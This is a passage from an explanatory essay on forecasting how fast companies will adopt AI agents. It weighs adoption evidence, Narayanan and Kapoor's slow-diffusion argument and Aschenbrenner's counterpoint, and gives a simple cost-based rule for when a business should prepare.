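Defenders of the old base rates have more trouble explaining revenue, because it depends on customers as well as models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts were close on most tests of AI ability, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains only part of the error. Even enthusiasts can therefore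 underestimate demand, though most companies may not have changed how they work, because spending can grow this fast if some customers become very heavy users.

### How quickly people and companies adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI's abilities can improve quickly while its economic effects take decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power, nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station.

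Individuals have adopted generative AI much faster than that. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared US surveys taken soon after the first mass-market version of each technology appeared:

| Technology | Time since first mass-market product | Share of US adults using it |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 2 years | About 40% |
| Internet | 2 years | About 20% |
| Personal computer | 3 years | About 20% |

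Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this comparison ignores how much people use each technology and what it costs. Someone who tried ChatGPT once for free counts as a user, just like someone who spent thousands of dollars on a PC in 1984 and probably used it often. The expert panel's starting figure supports them, because AI was assisting with only 4.1% of US work hours even though a far larger share of adults had used it.

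Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, responded to the electricity argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that could join a company like a new employee and use the same software and messages as everyone else, so the company would have little to redesign. This would remove one cause of delay, but a bank would still have to decide what an agent may do without approval and who pays for its mistakes. Companies already limit what new employees may do alone, and they can hold those employees responsible.

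Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's compromise that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate pessimists predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Patel has since become more optimistic and now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many others remain sceptical.

A reader can use both sides' arguments by estimating how likely very capable AI is, and then how quickly companies would use it. For example, we can treat the estimate of about 20% for agents making 15% of all work decisions by the end of 2028 as the probability if AI does not surpass top experts before then. The table shows how the overall probability changes if there is some chance that it does.

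| Chance that AI surpasses top experts before 2028 | Chance that agents then make 15% of decisions by the end of 2028 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 55% |

Raising the chance of such AI from 10% to 50% adds 12 percentage points. Becoming much more confident that companies would use it promptly adds another 20. So people who agree about AI progress can still disagree widely about the use of agents at work. The evidence on adoption supports an estimate near the top two rows, so 25–35% is a sensible range for the original forecast if Gartner counts decisions by the working time they take.

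### Direction, size, date and form

A company rarely needs one probability for a whole forecast, because its decisions depend on different parts of it.

The *direction* of change deserves the most confidence. Agents can already do useful work, they are improving quickly, and programmers keep using them. They will very likely do more work in five years than they do now. It is therefore safe to make preparations that would be useful anyway, such as keeping accurate records or writing tests for important software.

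The probability for a forecast about *size* should start in the 5–25% range for adoption forecasts. A long, steady trend is a good reason to move outside that range, but one year of growth from almost nothing, as in agent shopping, is not.

The *date* is best given as several probabilities, such as 25% by 2028, 45% by 2031 and 65% by 2035, which are more useful to a planner than "by 2028". Some adoption forecasts have done well on timing. Kott and Perconti cite annual reviews of forecasts about when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Forecasts made ten years ahead were off by only about one to three years on average. The reviews apparently relied on experts' opinions of whether a technology had reached 30%, so the true errors may be larger.

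Forecasts about *form* deserve the least confidence. OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout six months after launching it, and Muse overtook earlier shopping agents within weeks. For a shop, making its ordinary pages easy for any agent to use is safer than paying for a connection that works with only one.

Readers who don't want to estimate the probabilities themselves can increasingly get help from AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that these now equal or beat the best people on standard questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals scored higher than a team of the ten best bots, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers still have to write a question with a clear resolution rule, and Alexander says researchers haven't yet established how well AI answers conditional questions, such as how a new law would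 affect the use of agents.

The right probability for acting depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the shift arrives on time, *L* the cost of being unprepared if it does, and *E* the cost of preparing too early if it doesn't. Preparing now is cheaper on average when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*E*,

or when *p* is greater than *E*/(*E* + *L*). If the two mistakes cost the same, a company should prepare only when the chance is above 50%. If being late would cost $4 million and being early $1 million, it should prepare at anything above 20%. A travel agency that could lose its customers to agents might sensibly act on a 25% forecast that a furniture maker ignores.

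Companies can also prepare in stages. Craig McCaw bought cellular licences while they were cheap and didn't need AT&T's forecast to be right. A company that would suffer badly from being late can do the same by starting with a small trial, choosing tools it can replace, and deciding in advance what evidence would make it spend more. For a shop, that evidence might be agents placing 2% of its orders for three months in a row.
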